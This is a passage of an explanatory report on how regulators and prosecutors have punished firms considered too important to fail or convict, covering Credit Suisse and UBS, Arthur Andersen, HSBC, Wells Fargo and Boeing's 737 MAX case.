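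In its December 2023 report, *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, FINMA counted 11 completed enforcement proceedings against Credit Suisse since 2012, along with nine reprimands and 16 criminal complaints. The Federal Council concluded that irregularities at the bank had continued for years despite these actions. A parliamentary inquiry, which reported in December 2024, blamed the collapse on the bank's management. It also found FINMA's supervision only partly effective and criticized the generous capital relief that FINMA had granted the bank in 2017.

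FINMA could not impose fines. It could reprimand the bank, order it to correct problems, confiscate illegal profits and, as a last resort, withdraw its license. Credit Suisse could tolerate the milder measures, and withdrawing the license would have closed a systemic bank. This gap suggests that FINMA needed a penalty of intermediate severity, but it is not clear that fines would have been enough, since foreign authorities fined Credit Suisse and the scandals continued.

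Clients punished Credit Suisse in a way that FINMA could not. They could move their money to another bank without having to consider the effect on the Swiss economy, so their threat to leave was much more credible than a threat to withdraw the license. But leaving was a crude sanction, because clients left in large numbers years after much of the misconduct, and the second run began when American banks were failing for other reasons.

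### The AT1 bonds in court

When a bank fails, shareholders usually lose everything before any bondholder loses money. But the contracts for Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds provided for a complete write-off if the bank received emergency government support, and FINMA relied on this clause. Investors argued that shareholders should have borne the losses first. The Expert Group points out that the bonds would have been written off under every option the authorities considered. In a bail-in, however, shareholders would also have lost everything, so the investors would have had no basis for their complaint.

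In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in a lead case that FINMA's order lacked a sufficient legal basis. According to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

Bondholders have also tried foreign and international courts. In July 2026 an American appeals court dismissed a claim for about $370 million, ruling that Switzerland was immune because it had acted as a regulator (Bluewin, *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*). Japanese investors have begun arbitration under a trade treaty between Japan and Switzerland. In *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, Khosa (2026) argues that the Swiss ruling strengthens such claims, but Khosa's law firm is organizing a group of bondholders and has an interest in saying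 so.

The Swiss Supreme Court has sided with the government on other parts of the rescue. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) reports that the court upheld the use of emergency powers and rejected a claim for damages against the state. In September 2026 the court also upheld the bonus cuts, in a case that could affect about 1,000 former employees. The employees could argue that UBS had since ended the state aid, but the court held that merely postponing the bonuses would still let bankers benefit from the rescue. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* quotes the judges as saying that this "creates perverse incentives".

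The AT1 appeal also matters for future crises. If the bondholders win, the authorities may have to compensate them, and a regulator that fears such a bill will hesitate to order another write-off quickly. If the bondholders lose, investors will know that AT1 bonds can become worthless while shareholders are paid, and will probably demand higher interest.

### A larger bank with no Swiss buyer

The merger dealt with Credit Suisse's crisis but made the too-big-to-fail problem larger. UBS, which had needed a state rescue in 2008, is now the only global systemically important bank based in Switzerland. If it fails, no other Swiss bank is large enough to take it over. The Expert Group also warned that UBS had gained political weight and become harder to supervise.

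The government's most disputed reform would require UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries with more equity. Suppose the parent bank owns foreign subsidiaries worth 100. Under the current rules, its own equity has to cover roughly 45, and it can borrow the rest. If the parent had to sell the subsidiaries for only 40 in a crisis, it would lose 60, which would use up the 45 and another 15 of the capital that protects the rest of the bank. If equity had to cover 90, the parent could bear the same loss and have 30 left. Higher capital would therefore make it easier to sell parts of the bank without bringing down the whole.

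The government wanted equity to cover 100 percent, and UBS wants no more than 50. Parliament's upper house backed 90 percent in September 2026, and a lower-house committee backed the same figure by 13 votes to 12 on November 24. UBS would need an extra $16 billion of capital to meet the requirement, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*. The lower house is due to consider it on December 16, according to UA.News' *Swiss regulator approves UBS crisis plan*.

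UBS says the rule would put it at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Schweizer Parlamentsausschuss fordert dickere UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026), the bank is studying whether to move its headquarters abroad and plans to present its findings in February 2027. The possibility of a move discourages Switzerland from imposing strict rules, just as collateral damage discourages punishment. But a move would also relieve Switzerland of much of the burden of rescuing the bank, so the threat is weaker than it looks.

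In August 2026, the government proposed a separate package that would require the largest banks to prepare a minimum amount of collateral for central bank loans. It would also make banks record which senior managers are responsible for which decisions, and would let FINMA intervene earlier and impose fines. UBS supports preparing collateral but wants clearer limits on FINMA's powers and a way to challenge its decisions in court.

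On November 25, 2026, FINMA formally approved UBS's recovery plan for the first time since the takeover. In a separate assessment, it judged that a single-point-of-entry bail-in of UBS was feasible but would need extensive government-backed loans, according to AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026). *Finanzmarktaufsicht* (Hirt, 2026) reports that the aim is to avoid emergency law and the use of public money to cover losses. This is only partly reassuring, because the plan for Credit Suisse was also ready to carry out.

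FINMA now wants the legal power to order a sale of the whole bank, or an orderly exit through several partial sales, as alternatives to a bail-in. This would fill the gap in the 2023 preparations. But selling all of UBS would require a foreign buyer willing to take it on during a crisis, so partial sales may be more useful.

### What one bypass proves

The Financial Stability Board called the bank failures of early 2023 the first real test of the resolution rules on a larger scale, and Credit Suisse was the only global systemically important bank among them. Its merger went ahead without the bail-in, so it is unknown whether the bail-in would have succeeded. Some critics still concluded from the merger that the resolution rules do not work.

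The case is stronger evidence of what the authorities are willing to do. Suppose that at the start of 2023 an investor thought it equally likely that the Swiss authorities would use a bail-in whenever one was ready, only if they could find no buyer, or never. The merger rules out the first possibility. It does not help the investor choose between the other two, because the authorities would have accepted UBS's offer in either case. For a bank that has a buyer, the investor's estimate of the chance of a bail-in falls from one in three to zero. For a bank without one, such as UBS today, it falls from two in three to one in two.

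These invented numbers show why the bypass weakens confidence in the rules without destroying it. The lack of a buyer could even make a bail-in of UBS more likely, because the main alternative would be a government takeover of a bank that is very large compared with the Swiss economy. But it would impose losses on more investors than a bail-in of Credit Suisse would have, and the authorities thought even the smaller bail-in too dangerous in a nervous market. The Federal Council has also declined to rule out using emergency law again, so bondholders still have some reason to hope for a rescue.

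## Prosecuting large firms, from Arthur Andersen to HSBC

Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to a crime in the United States in 2014 and stayed in business for nine more years. For more than a decade before that plea, American prosecutors had avoided convicting very large firms, partly because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed after being prosecuted in 2002.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

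Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. When the SEC began investigating Enron, Andersen staff destroyed Enron records, and prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice.

Samuel Buell, who worked on the Enron prosecutions and later became a law professor, writes that after Andersen refused to plead guilty, prosecutors offered it a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which they file charges and later drop them if the firm pays, reforms and keeps to the terms. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, which summarizes Buell's account, Andersen turned this down before and after the indictment because it wanted the government to clear it completely. Buell has a reason to defend the indictment, but Andersen also had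 a long history of trouble with regulators, which made another lenient settlement hard to justify.

A grand jury indicted Arthur Andersen on March 7, 2002, and the government announced the charge a week later. A jury convicted the firm in June after a six-week trial. Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed its business, as Ainslie points out in *Indicting corporations revisited*. The court fined it only $500,000, but about 28,000 of its employees in the United States lost their jobs.

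In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong. In their business school case on the firm, Diermeier and Crawford call these grounds narrow and technical, but knowledge of wrongdoing is a central question in an obstruction trial.

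Andersen might have collapsed even without a prosecution, because an auditor's main asset is its reputation and the Enron scandal had ruined Andersen's. An article in Mises Daily compared the share prices of 20 companies that Andersen audited with those of 20 similar companies that used other auditors. Andersen's clients were trading at a discount of about 6 percent before the indictment became public, and many were already leaving the firm. But investors expected an indictment by then, so the timing cannot separate the effect of the prosecution from that of the scandal.

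Prosecutors mostly concluded that the indictment had destroyed Andersen. *Too Big to Prosecute* (Foster, 2015) describes how the Justice Department began to consider collateral consequences after the firm closed, and how agreements that avoided a trial multiplied after a 2003 memo by the deputy attorney general, Larry Thompson. The concern was older than the Andersen case. According to *Structural Reform Prosecution* (Garrett, 2007), federal prosecutors had rarely charged whole organizations because they feared the consequences. In 1999 Eric Holder, then a senior Justice Department official, wrote a memo advising prosecutors to consider the economic damage a corporate conviction might do. Andersen became a memorable example of this concern, and deferred prosecution agreements gave prosecutors an alternative to seeking a conviction.

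### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

American law makes it easy to convict a company. A company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if they disobeyed orders and the company had a good program for preventing crime. A company that expects to lose at trial therefore has a strong reason to negotiate.

A deferred prosecution agreement usually goes through these steps:

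1. Prosecutors and the company's lawyers negotiate the charges, the payment, the reforms and a written statement of what the company did.
2. The company admits the statement of facts and gives up its right to have a grand jury consider the charges.
3. Prosecutors file the charges in court and ask the judge to put the case on hold.
4. For a fixed period, often two or three years, the company carries out the reforms, sometimes under an independent monitor.
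5. If the company keeps to the terms, prosecutors drop the charges. If they decide that it has broken them, as they did with Boeing in 2024, they can take it to trial and use its own admissions against it.

A *non-prosecution agreement* can contain the same payment and reforms, but prosecutors do not file charges unless the company breaks the agreement.

| | Guilty plea | Deferred prosecution agreement | Non-prosecution agreement |
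|---|---|---|---|
| Charges filed in court | Yes | Yes, then put on hold | No |
| Company admits the facts | Yes | Almost always | Almost always |
| Payment, reforms, monitor | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Judge's role | Accepts the plea and sentences the company | Approves the delay | None |
| Conviction | Yes | Only if prosecutors revive the case | Only if prosecutors file charges later |

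The company's admissions make a conviction easier to win, but they don't reduce the damage it would cause, which weakens the threat in the last step. If prosecutors thought a bank too important to convict in the first year of an agreement, they will probably think the same in the third.

### Penalties that follow a conviction

Under SEC rules, an accountant convicted of a felony loses the right to practice before the agency, and a firm that audits public companies cannot survive without that right. Andersen's conviction therefore threatened its survival in a way that the $500,000 fine did not. Many other industries have similar rules. A convicted bank may lose its charter, or permission to operate, and a drug maker convicted of health care fraud can no longer sell to Medicare.

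Lawmakers often make such penalties automatic so that officials cannot go easy on a powerful offender, but this can lead to milder punishment. Suppose convicting a firm provides deterrence worth 10 and does collateral damage of 2. The prosecutor will seek a conviction. If a new law requires any convicted firm to close, the deterrence might rise to 15 and the damage to 50. The prosecutor will now settle instead.

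These penalties are not fully automatic. Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, note that most federal agencies can exempt a firm from a "mandatory" exclusion if they judge that it poses little future risk. Prosecutors can also place the conviction on an affiliate that does not need the license. An agency can exclude a firm that was never convicted if the agency proves the misconduct in its own proceedings.

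Alexander and Arlen also argue that a conviction does no more harm to a firm's reputation than a deferred prosecution agreement based on the same facts. Customers and lenders want to know whether the firm is likely to cheat them, and either outcome can give them the same information. If so, critics overstate how lenient these agreements are and prosecutors how dangerous convictions are. The argument is theoretical, though, and least convincing for banks, because a lender may pull its money out of a convicted bank it still trusts if it expects other lenders to leave.

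### What HSBC did

HSBC, a British bank with a large American subsidiary, admitted two kinds of misconduct in December 2012. The first was weak controls against money laundering. From 2006 to 2009 the American subsidiary gave Mexico its lowest risk rating and did not monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank, or the more than $9.4 billion in American banknotes it bought from that bank. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American subsidiary.

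The second was evasion of American sanctions on countries such as Iran, Cuba and Sudan. From the mid-1990s to 2006, HSBC allowed about $660 million in prohibited payments to pass through American banks. Staff removed the names of sanctioned customers and countries from the payment messages, some of which carried notes such as "do not mention Iran." The bank's compliance officers in the United States complained for years to their superiors abroad, who let the practice continue.

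HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, a record at the time, and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. One analyst estimated that the payment equaled about five weeks of the bank's income. Neither the bank nor any of its employees faced trial for these offenses. Foster contrasts this with G&A Check Cashing, a small company that prosecutors charged over a much smaller money-laundering scheme and whose top executives faced prison.

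### The decision not to seek a guilty plea

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from the House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the committee's Republican staff based on internal Treasury emails. On a call on September 4, 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies that the department was considering a guilty plea for the money-laundering offenses. Emails from that week describe this as the section's own recommendation, which senior officials still had to approve. British regulators on the call were taken aback.

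On September 10, the British finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve, with a copy to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner. He complained that American authorities were demanding more from British banks than from American ones, and warned that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread financial panic, particularly in Europe and Asia.

The agencies spoke again the next day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that after a guilty plea or conviction, the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter, and its staff could not rule one out. The British regulators called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and argued that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a global financial disaster. The Justice Department was still "very strongly considering a prosecution,"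 one official wrote, but its leaders wanted to understand the consequences first.

For weeks afterward, prosecutors stayed away from the joint calls. On November 7, Holder, by now attorney general, and other officials met HSBC's executives and offered a deferred prosecution agreement. They presented it as "take-it-or-leave-it" and wanted it public within a week, but negotiations lasted another month and HSBC obtained changes. The first draft required executives to lose their whole bonus for a failing compliance score, but the final version made this penalty optional and limited it to senior executives. The final agreement also gave the bank and its staff conditional protection from prosecution for certain payments involving terrorists and weapons traffickers that HSBC had already disclosed.

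The staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled the recommendation because they feared for the financial system. The order of events supports this, and HSBC had already conceded many of the violations, so weak evidence cannot explain the decision. But the staff were investigating an administration of the other party in an election year, and the committee never officially adopted their report. The Justice Department did not hand over its own records, and no published email contains Holder's reasons. The staff also made a weaker claim in the body of the report than in its headings, writing only that the documents "appear to show" why the leaders decided as they did.

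Prosecutors do not seem to have had a reliable estimate of the damage they feared. The Treasury told them it could not offer "any meaningful assessment" of what a criminal case would do. The most alarming predictions came from British officials, who had a duty to protect British banks. The American government also largely controlled the sanction that prosecutors feared. The Comptroller's staff expected him to consult the deputy attorney general before deciding whether to hold a hearing, so the Justice Department would have had a say in that decision. The government could have tried to settle the charter question before announcing a plea.

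### Holder's testimony

On March 6, 2013, three months after the settlement, Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some banks had become so large "that it does become difficult for us to prosecute them." He said the department received warnings that prosecution could harm the national or even the world economy, and that these warnings made it more hesitant to bring charges.

The remark caused an outcry. On May 15, he told the House Judiciary Committee that people had misconstrued it. He said he had meant only that the possible consequences sometimes made such cases difficult, and that "banks are not too big to jail." He added that prosecutors would bring any case they could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. A week later, the acting head of the department's criminal division testified that collateral consequences were never the deciding factor.

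The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a prosecutor can find a case difficult and still bring it. But the second is hard to reconcile with the HSBC case, in which the bank had admitted the facts. The staff of the House Financial Services Committee accused Holder of misleading Congress. The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* went further and treated the HSBC emails as proof that he had also lacked the will to prosecute bankers over the 2008 crisis. The emails cannot prove that, because the crisis cases involved different conduct and evidence.

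The department's policy also raises a question of fairness. The same official testified that collateral consequences "never enter into the equation" when prosecutors charge individuals. Prosecutors would weigh the harm to a bank's employees, but not the harm to children whose parent goes to prison. Foster suggests considering such consequences for everyone, including small companies and individuals, though she concedes that this would make the law less predictable.

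### Whether convictions kill companies

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used a database of corporate convictions compiled by Garrett and found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* describes an early draft of the paper, which covered 51 convicted companies. Of these, 36 were still listed on the same stock exchange with no merger or change of name, and another 11 had merged or been bought on good terms. The other four had failed, but for reasons that Markoff judged unrelated to their convictions.

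Andersen was not in this sample because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares. The sample is also too small to rule out a rare disaster. If each conviction carried a 2 percent chance of destroying the company, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that 51 convictions destroyed no companies. A prosecutor might accept that risk for a maker of auto parts but not for a global bank.

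Selection is a more serious problem. Suppose 90 of 100 guilty companies would certainly survive a conviction, and each of the other 10 would have an even chance of collapse. If prosecutors can roughly tell which is which, they will convict companies from the first group and offer agreements to the second. Every convicted company will then survive, although convicting all 100 would destroy about five. Companies add to this selection, because managers are more willing to plead guilty if they know the company can bear the consequences.

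Markoff partly accepts the point. He would keep deferred prosecution agreements for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, such as an auditor that would lose the right to audit. His figures are therefore good evidence against giving these agreements to ordinary manufacturers and retailers, but they are little help in judging the HSBC case, which would require evidence from convictions of systemically important banks.

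### Guilty pleas with waivers

Several such convictions followed within three years of the HSBC settlement, and none caused a panic. In May 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping American clients evade taxes and agreed to pay $2.6 billion. A few weeks later BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, pleaded guilty to violating sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. In 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to rigging currency markets.

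Officials had prepared for the pleas by limiting the penalties that would normally follow. Prosecutors consulted the banks' regulators beforehand, and no regulator revoked a charter. The SEC exempted Credit Suisse from a rule that bars convicted firms from advising mutual funds. Under another rule, a banking group's asset managers can lose a special status they rely on to manage pension money if any part of the group is convicted. The Labor Department let Credit Suisse's and BNP's asset managers keep that status, subject to conditions.

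In addition to BNP's financial penalties, New York's bank regulator barred parts of the bank from processing certain dollar payments through New York for a year. The ban covered the lines of business most involved in the offenses, and it started about six months after the plea, which gave customers time to find another bank. The delay did little to undermine the regulator's aim of hurting BNP rather than the companies that used it.

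The case most like HSBC's came in October 2024, when the American arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to guard against money laundering and to conspiring to launder money. Criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. TD agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. These offenses raised the same concern about the bank's charter that officials had in 2012, but TD kept its charter and its customers could still use their accounts. HSBC was more important to international payments than TD, so a guilty plea in 2012 would have carried more risk. Still, TD's case shows that prosecutors can convict a large bank of this kind of crime without closing it.

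The waivers removed the most dangerous consequences of conviction, so the pleas don't show what would happen if a systemic bank were convicted and every penalty took effect. Nobody has tried that. Critics complained that the waivers made the pleas symbolic, and if Alexander and Arlen are right about reputation, a plea with full waivers differs little from a deferred prosecution agreement. An enforcer that wants to hurt a large bank therefore needs another sanction that it is willing to impose.

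### Growth caps

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank could continue all of its existing business but could not expand until it had improved its management and controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

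Such a cap costs little at first and more each year. A bank with $2 trillion in assets that earns 1 percent on them makes $20 billion a year. If it would otherwise grow by 5 percent a year, the cap costs it $1 billion in profit in the first year. By the seventh year the bank would have been 41 percent larger, so the cap costs it about $8 billion that year and about $31 billion in total. A fine of $31 billion might have endangered the bank, but a cap takes only profits that it has not yet earned. The bank can also shorten the penalty by fixing its problems faster, whereas a fine costs the same however slowly it reforms.

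The public loses much less, because existing customers keep their accounts and new ones can go to a competitor. Between 2017 and 2024 Wells Fargo's assets hardly changed, while JPMorgan Chase's rose from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion. This made the threat credible, but it also helped the largest American bank grow. The cap would have been much harder to maintain if Wells Fargo's main competitors had been capped too.

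The Federal Reserve relaxed even this sanction slightly in an emergency. In April 2020, when the government needed banks to pass pandemic loans to small businesses, the Fed stopped counting those loans toward Wells Fargo's cap but kept the cap for everything else.

When TD pleaded guilty, the Comptroller's office imposed a similar cap, limiting the combined assets of TD's two American banks to about $434 billion. It could also order the banks to shrink by up to 7 percent if they missed the deadlines for reform. This let the regulator escalate without closing the banks, an option the Swiss regulator had lacked with Credit Suisse.

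### Repeat offenders and current policy

In 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10 and 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. Markoff blames deferred prosecution agreements, which he says have "spectacularly failed" to prevent repeat offenses. But Monaco's figure cannot show that convictions work better. It also includes companies with hundreds of thousands of employees, some of whom will probably break the law whatever the company does.

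Individual cases can also mislead. HSBC signed another deferred prosecution agreement in January 2018, a month after the first one ended, but it covered currency trades made in 2010 and 2011, before the first agreement, so it does not show a relapse. Credit Suisse is a clearer example of a repeat offender. It pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping Americans hide money from the tax authorities and received a $2.6 billion penalty. In May 2025 one of its companies, by then part of UBS, pleaded guilty to the same kind of crime and admitted that the bank had broken its 2014 plea agreement.

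In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases except antitrust. Prosecutors will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own crime, cooperates and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as especially serious or widespread misconduct. The company then pays no fine and gets no monitor, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies that narrowly miss the conditions can get a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50 to 75 percent lower, according to an analysis on Mondaq, and prosecutors have discretion over the remaining cases. Another law firm, AGG, says prosecutors also take a broader view of a company's past offenses under the policy.

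The policy aims to make companies report crimes that prosecutors might never discover, and to help prosecutors reach the individuals responsible. But this leniency is worth less to a company that does not expect severe punishment. Suppose a company finds a crime that the authorities have a 20 percent chance of discovering, and that reporting it would cost 10 in repayments and reforms. If a conviction would cost the company 100, staying silent has an expected cost of 20, so it reports. If the company is a systemic bank that expects nothing worse than a deferred prosecution agreement costing 40, staying silent has an expected cost of only 8, so it does not report.

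## The criminal case against Boeing

American prosecutors hesitated to convict large banks because they feared a panic that would spread to other banks. Convicting Boeing would be unlikely to cause a panic, but many of its customers have no practical alternative. Airbus is the only other major maker of large passenger jets, and its order book is full for years. The American armed forces also depend on tankers and helicopters that only Boeing makes. Between 2021 and 2025 the Justice Department charged Boeing with a crime, put the case on hold, revived it, negotiated a guilty plea and finally dropped the charge.

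### Two crashes and a $2.5 billion agreement

Airlines began flying Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Boeing presented it as an update of an older plane that would need little new pilot training, but the MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. A unit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need before they switch to a new version of a plane. Boeing later admitted that its employees had deceived this unit about MCAS. Because of the deception, the unit set the training requirements without knowing how the software worked.

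A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. According to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, investigators also examined the plane's certification and the crews' performance.

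In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA, but not with causing the 346 deaths. The same day, the department filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which would let Boeing avoid a trial if it kept to the terms. The table shows what Boeing agreed to pay or invest under that agreement and a second settlement in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

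| | 2021 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | 243.6 | 243.6 |
| Victims' families | 500 | 444.5 |
| Airlines that bought the plane | 1,770 | 0 |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programs | 0 | 455 |
| Total | 2,513.6 | 1,143.1 |

The fine made up less than 10 percent of the 2021 total. About 70 percent went to Boeing's customers, and Boeing had already set that money aside in its accounts.

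The department had not consulted the victims' families, and later apologized for this. In February 2020 it told a representative of some families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. Judge Reed O'Connor, who oversaw the case in Texas, ruled that the department had violated the families' right to confer with prosecutors, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

### The door plug and the rejected plea

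On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and had not recorded the work or put back the four bolts that held the plug in place.

In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing disputed this, and both sides later agreed in writing that the findings were the department's own view. The department acknowledged that Boeing had set up a compliance office and trained employees to be open with regulators, but found that it had not extended its anti-fraud controls far enough into its factories. Before delivering a MAX to an American customer, Boeing certifies to the FAA that the plane is airworthy, and the employee who signs relies on the factory's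 records. Boeing had recognized in its own assessments that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver unsafe planes, but senior executives still prioritized moving planes through the factories.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, serve a term of probation and accept an independent monitor for three years. It also agreed to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, which the U.S. Department of Justice said in a filing would raise Boeing's yearly compliance spending by about 75 percent over what it had planned.

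O'Connor rejected the plea that December. OPB (2025) reported his objection that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor. He also objected that Boeing could veto the government's choice. Neither objection concerned Boeing's ability to survive a conviction, and the two sides could have negotiated another plea deal with a different way of choosing the monitor.

### Why the government dropped the charge

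In May 2025 the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked Judge Reed O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing again admitted the facts and agreed that they amounted to a crime, but it would not be convicted. The agreement also let Boeing choose its own consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

The U.S. Department of Justice gave its reasons for settling in its *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025). The settlement guaranteed money and reforms immediately, while a jury might acquit Boeing. The company had improved its compliance program, and the FAA had stationed many full-time inspectors at its main factories. Relatives of more than 110 victims supported the agreement, favored settling before trial or did not object. Some wrote that every new hearing revived their grief.

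Other relatives wanted a trial. In the department's motion, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *DOJ Motions to Dismiss 737 MAX Lawsuit* (2025), prosecutors argued that these families were assuming a broader case than the government would present. The charge concerned false information about training, so a trial might not have produced the full account of the crashes that the families hoped for.

The objecting families, relatives of 29 of the victims, called the fear of acquittal baseless. They also argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction by compensating victims, that it needed an independent monitor, and that the fine was below the legal maximum. The law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime or twice the loss it caused. The department put the maximum at $487.2 million, including what Boeing had paid in 2021. The families' lawyers, who counted the deaths as a loss, had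 asked in 2024 for more than $24 billion.

O'Connor agreed with much of this. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's claim of litigation risk "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the charge. The government pointed out that a jury had acquitted a Boeing test pilot over the same events. O'Connor answered that the acquittal, if anything, helped the case against Boeing, because the pilot's main defense had been that he was a scapegoat for the company's failures.

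The confession made an acquittal unlikely, but even a small risk could favor a settlement. The agreement already included the maximum fine, as the department read the law. If a conviction would have brought the same fine and compensation, $688 million in total, and the chance of acquittal was 5 percent, a trial would have reduced the expected payment by about $34 million. A trial was justified only if a conviction and a court-supervised monitor were worth more than that to the public. O'Connor's stronger objection was therefore that the agreement lacked a monitor. The department had insisted in 2024 that Boeing could not reform itself without one, but it now let the company choose its own consultant.

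### The dismissal and the appeals

O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." Binding precedent allowed him to refuse the dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, for instance because of a bribe, or had given no real reasons. The families had not alleged corruption.

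The Justice Department had promised Boeing that it would not prosecute even if the judge denied its motion to dismiss the case, so a denial would not have led to a trial. Economists usually recommend that enforcers commit to punishment to make their threats credible, but the department committed to leniency before a court could review its decision.

On March 31, 2026, a federal appeals court refused the families' request to revive the case. The judges held that the department had consulted the families adequately in 2025 and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the merits of a dismissal. They did not rule on the families' complaint about the secret talks before the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had released the department from that agreement and left nothing to challenge. *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reports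 that the families called this a loophole that lets companies game the courts. The court declined to rehear the case on May 22, and its decision took effect on June 18, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. A law firm representing 93 clients has since announced that payments from the $444.5 million fund were starting, averaging about $1.28 million for each person killed.

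Boeing could still face prosecution if it breaks the new agreement, which lasts two years, though the Justice Department can extend it by up to a year or end it early. But in 2024 the department already had a confession and a breach, and it did not go to trial.

### What a conviction could have done to defense contracts

A conviction could have jeopardized Boeing's status as a federal contractor, experts said in a report carried by Fortune (2025). Boeing could have lost that status through *debarment*, a ban on new government contracts that usually lasts up to three years. Boeing's defense and space business brought in more than a third of its revenue in 2024.

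A fraud conviction does not automatically lead to debarment. An official in the contracting agency decides whether the company can be trusted now, considering its reforms and cooperation. A separate rule stops agencies from giving contracts to a company convicted of a felony in the past 24 months, but it does not apply if an official has considered debarment and found it unnecessary. Existing contracts normally continue even after debarment, so the armed forces would not have lost planes already on order.

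If an agency debarred Boeing, the agency's head could still approve a particular contract for a compelling reason. One example in the Pentagon's rules is that only the debarred company can supply what the military needs. The Air Force could, for instance, buy parts for its Boeing tankers under a waiver but exclude Boeing from the competition for a new drone that four companies could build. The waiver protects the military, but it also means that a company with no competitors can expect to lose little from debarment.

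The Air Force has punished Boeing when another company could do the work. In July 2003 it suspended three of Boeing's space units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during a competition for rocket launches. It also moved seven launches to Lockheed. The suspension lasted about 20 months. In 2006 the two companies merged their rocket businesses, so the Air Force could not have punished Boeing this way again until SpaceX qualified for such launches in 2015.

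The criminal case did not stop Boeing from winning new defense work. In March 2025, after Boeing had confessed and while the charge was still pending, the Air Force chose it to build its next fighter jet, the F-47. The agreement signed that May did not bind the Pentagon, which could still have begun debarment proceedings based on Boeing's admissions. Avoiding a conviction removed one legal trigger for debarment, but Boeing's main protection was that the military needed its products.

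### Whether Boeing's importance decided the outcome

The public record on Boeing contains nothing like the HSBC emails, in which officials discussed the damage a prosecution might do. Prosecutors list seven considerations in the 2025 agreement, and none concerns jobs, suppliers or defense contracts. The omission is only weak evidence that these concerns played no part, because the Justice Department's general policy tells prosecutors to weigh such consequences, and they need not explain publicly how they did so.

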